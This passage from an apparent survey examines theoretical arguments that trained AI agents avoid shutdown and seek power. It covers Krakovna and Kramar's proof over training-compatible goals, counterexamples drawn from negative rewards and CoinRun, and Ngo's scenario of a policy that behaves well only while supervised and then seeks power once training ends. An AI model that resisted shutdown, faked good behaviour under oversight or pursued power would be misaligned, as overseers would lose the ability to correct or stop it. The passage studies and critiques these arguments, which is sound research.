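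According to Turner and Tadepalli's summary, Turner argued more generally in 2022 that the gradients from reward change the network but don't ensure that it will try to maximize reward outside its training distribution. Whatever always accompanies reward in training receives the same reinforcement as reward. If an agent gets reward for putting away trash, for example, the updates strengthen whatever led it to do so, which need not include an aim of getting reward.

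The argument is less reassuring for a language model. Pretraining text includes discussions of tests, graders and rewards, so the model may reason about its grader from the first steps of reward training. If that reasoning helps it score higher, policy gradient makes the reasoning more likely. Whether the reasoning then carries over to other tasks is an empirical question.

Krakovna and Kramar try to predict power-seeking without knowing exactly what the agent has learned. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They assume the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in this set.

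The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or continue. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training, so their rewards can be rearranged freely without making the goal incompatible with training. The proof has three steps:

1. Shutdown pays its reward once, while the agent can return to certain other states again and again. With a high enough discount factor, the expected discounted number of visits to such a state is more than 1.
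2. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must therefore be higher than the reward of any of these states.
3. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of one of these states makes it better to go there and keep returning. Each of the $n$ states gives a different swap, so at least $n$ times as many goals favor continuing as favor shutdown.

The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals, or 90% if there are nine such states. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines which states count. A state the agent can stay in counts if it is at most 459 steps away when $\gamma=0.99$, or at most 22 steps away when $\gamma=0.9$.

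The proof also requires that no reward is negative, and the result can fail without this assumption. Suppose that every state's reward is between −1 and −0.1, perhaps because each step is penalized. With $\gamma=0.99$, continuing forever gives a return of at most −10, while shutdown gives at least −1. Shutdown is then optimal for every arrangement of the rewards. The original theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't depend on the sign of the rewards, because in their model the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward at every later step.

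A more basic objection is that a random draw from the compatible goals is a very poor model of how trained CoinRun agents generalized. Suppose a new level has 20 places where the agent could settle, none of which occurred in training. If all arrangements of their rewards are equally likely, the end of the level has the highest reward only one time in 20, and the chance that this happens in each of ten separate new levels is about $10^{-13}$. Yet trained agents went to the end again and again. There is therefore no obvious reason to trust the fraction $n/(n+1)$, which follows from assuming a random draw.

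The theorem might correctly predict that trained agents avoid shutdown even if it doesn't predict their exact destination, because agents that want to reach the end of the level and agents that want the coin both have a reason to avoid shutdown. This is plausible for agents that pursue a lasting goal and understand what shutdown would do to it. But then these properties of the agent support the prediction, and the count of compatible goals adds little. The agent need not store a goal explicitly, as long as it acts consistently as if it had one. Krakovna and Kramar list both the learned goal and its random selection among the assumptions they want future work to examine.

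Ngo's paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that learned goals can lead to power-seeking even if the policy is not optimal. It describes a capable policy with broad, undesirable goals that behaves well as long as it expects supervisors to penalize bad behavior. The policy earns high reward in training, which reinforces the goals behind its good behavior. When it detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. In training, this policy can earn exactly as much reward as one that values good behavior for its own sake, so the argument depends on which goals networks tend to learn. Convergence theorems do not address that question.

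Even if a trained system pursues goals that make power useful, this may not determine its next action. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in many situations no measure of power ranks the agent's options. For example, an agent may have to choose between money and information, which help with different goals. The paper argues that predictions of power-seeking are more likely to hold if agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because that option would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives.
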